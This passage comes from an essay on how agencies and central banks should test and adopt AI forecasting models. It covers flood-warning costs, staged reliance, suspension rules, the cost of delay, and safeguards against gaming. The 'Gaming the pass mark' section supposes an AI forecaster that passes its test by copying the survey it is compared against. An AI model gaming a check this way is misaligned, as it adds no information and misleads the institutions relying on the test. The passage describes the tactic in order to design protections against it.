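The total is $200,000 for each warning, true or false, plus $1 million for each missed flood. The AI model saves $4.8 million, all of it from catching six extra floods. If those six came from a single storm, the agency has seen the model do better only once, so the pass mark requires the model to stay ahead after the agency removes the model's best storm from the record. Because there are only about 12 storms in two years, the agency should also test the model on past storms that were not in its training data.

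If the model passes, the agency first uses it for cheap steps, such as putting drivers on standby, and sends supplies only when the official forecast matches the model's. If the model does well for another season, the agency can send supplies based on either forecast.

The agency also needs a rule for when to stop using the model during a season. It could return to the official forecast alone if, in one year, the model misses two storms that the official forecast caught. Suppose a good model makes such a miss in one storm out of ten and a poor one in four out of ten. With six storms a year, the rule would suspend the good model about one year in nine and the poor one about three years in four. The agency can tolerate suspending a good model by mistake because the official forecast is still running.

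### Delay

The main objection to these steps is that careful institutions will go on using worse forecasts for years. The Bank of England's reforms support this objection, since Bernanke advised a phased approach and two years later Taylor described the rebuilding of the Bank's core models as unfinished. An AI model could also be retired before a three-year procedure approves it, and officials who dislike a new source could use the procedure to block it.

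Delaying reliance can even break a rule. Hughes, Carter and colleagues argue in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* that British analysts who refuse to use AI risk violating their own standard of comprehensive coverage, because they may miss patterns in the data. Their argument is about AI that sifts information, but it partly applies to AI that gives probabilities.

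The best reply is to apply the same pass mark to the old source. The Bank's market path for interest rates would have had trouble passing any test of predictive accuracy, yet it stayed in use for many years. The institution should also write down what will happen if the new source passes, and name a date and the official who must then use it or explain in writing why not. The American intelligence market had good results, but nobody had that duty. For AI forecasters, the side-by-side comparison of versions described earlier can sometimes replace a full retest.

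### Gaming the pass mark

People will also tailor forecasters to the pass mark. An AI forecaster could pass the central bank's test, "not much worse than the survey", by copying the survey, which would add no information. The bank can prevent this by collecting the AI's forecast before the survey comes out, or by also requiring that an average of the two be more accurate than the survey alone.

Vendors can enter many versions and advertise the one that passes. If 20 worthless versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is

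1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An institution should therefore make each vendor register its versions before testing and count the failures. It should also choose the test questions itself, after the versions are fixed, so that nobody can fill the record with easy questions.

The institution's own staff have similar temptations. A team that has spent two years on a new forecast will want it to pass, and under the British statistics rules the producer decides when its own figures are ready. The AQuA Book's independent checker is a better example to follow. That person should keep the written pass mark and do the scoring, and should not work for whoever bought or built the forecast.
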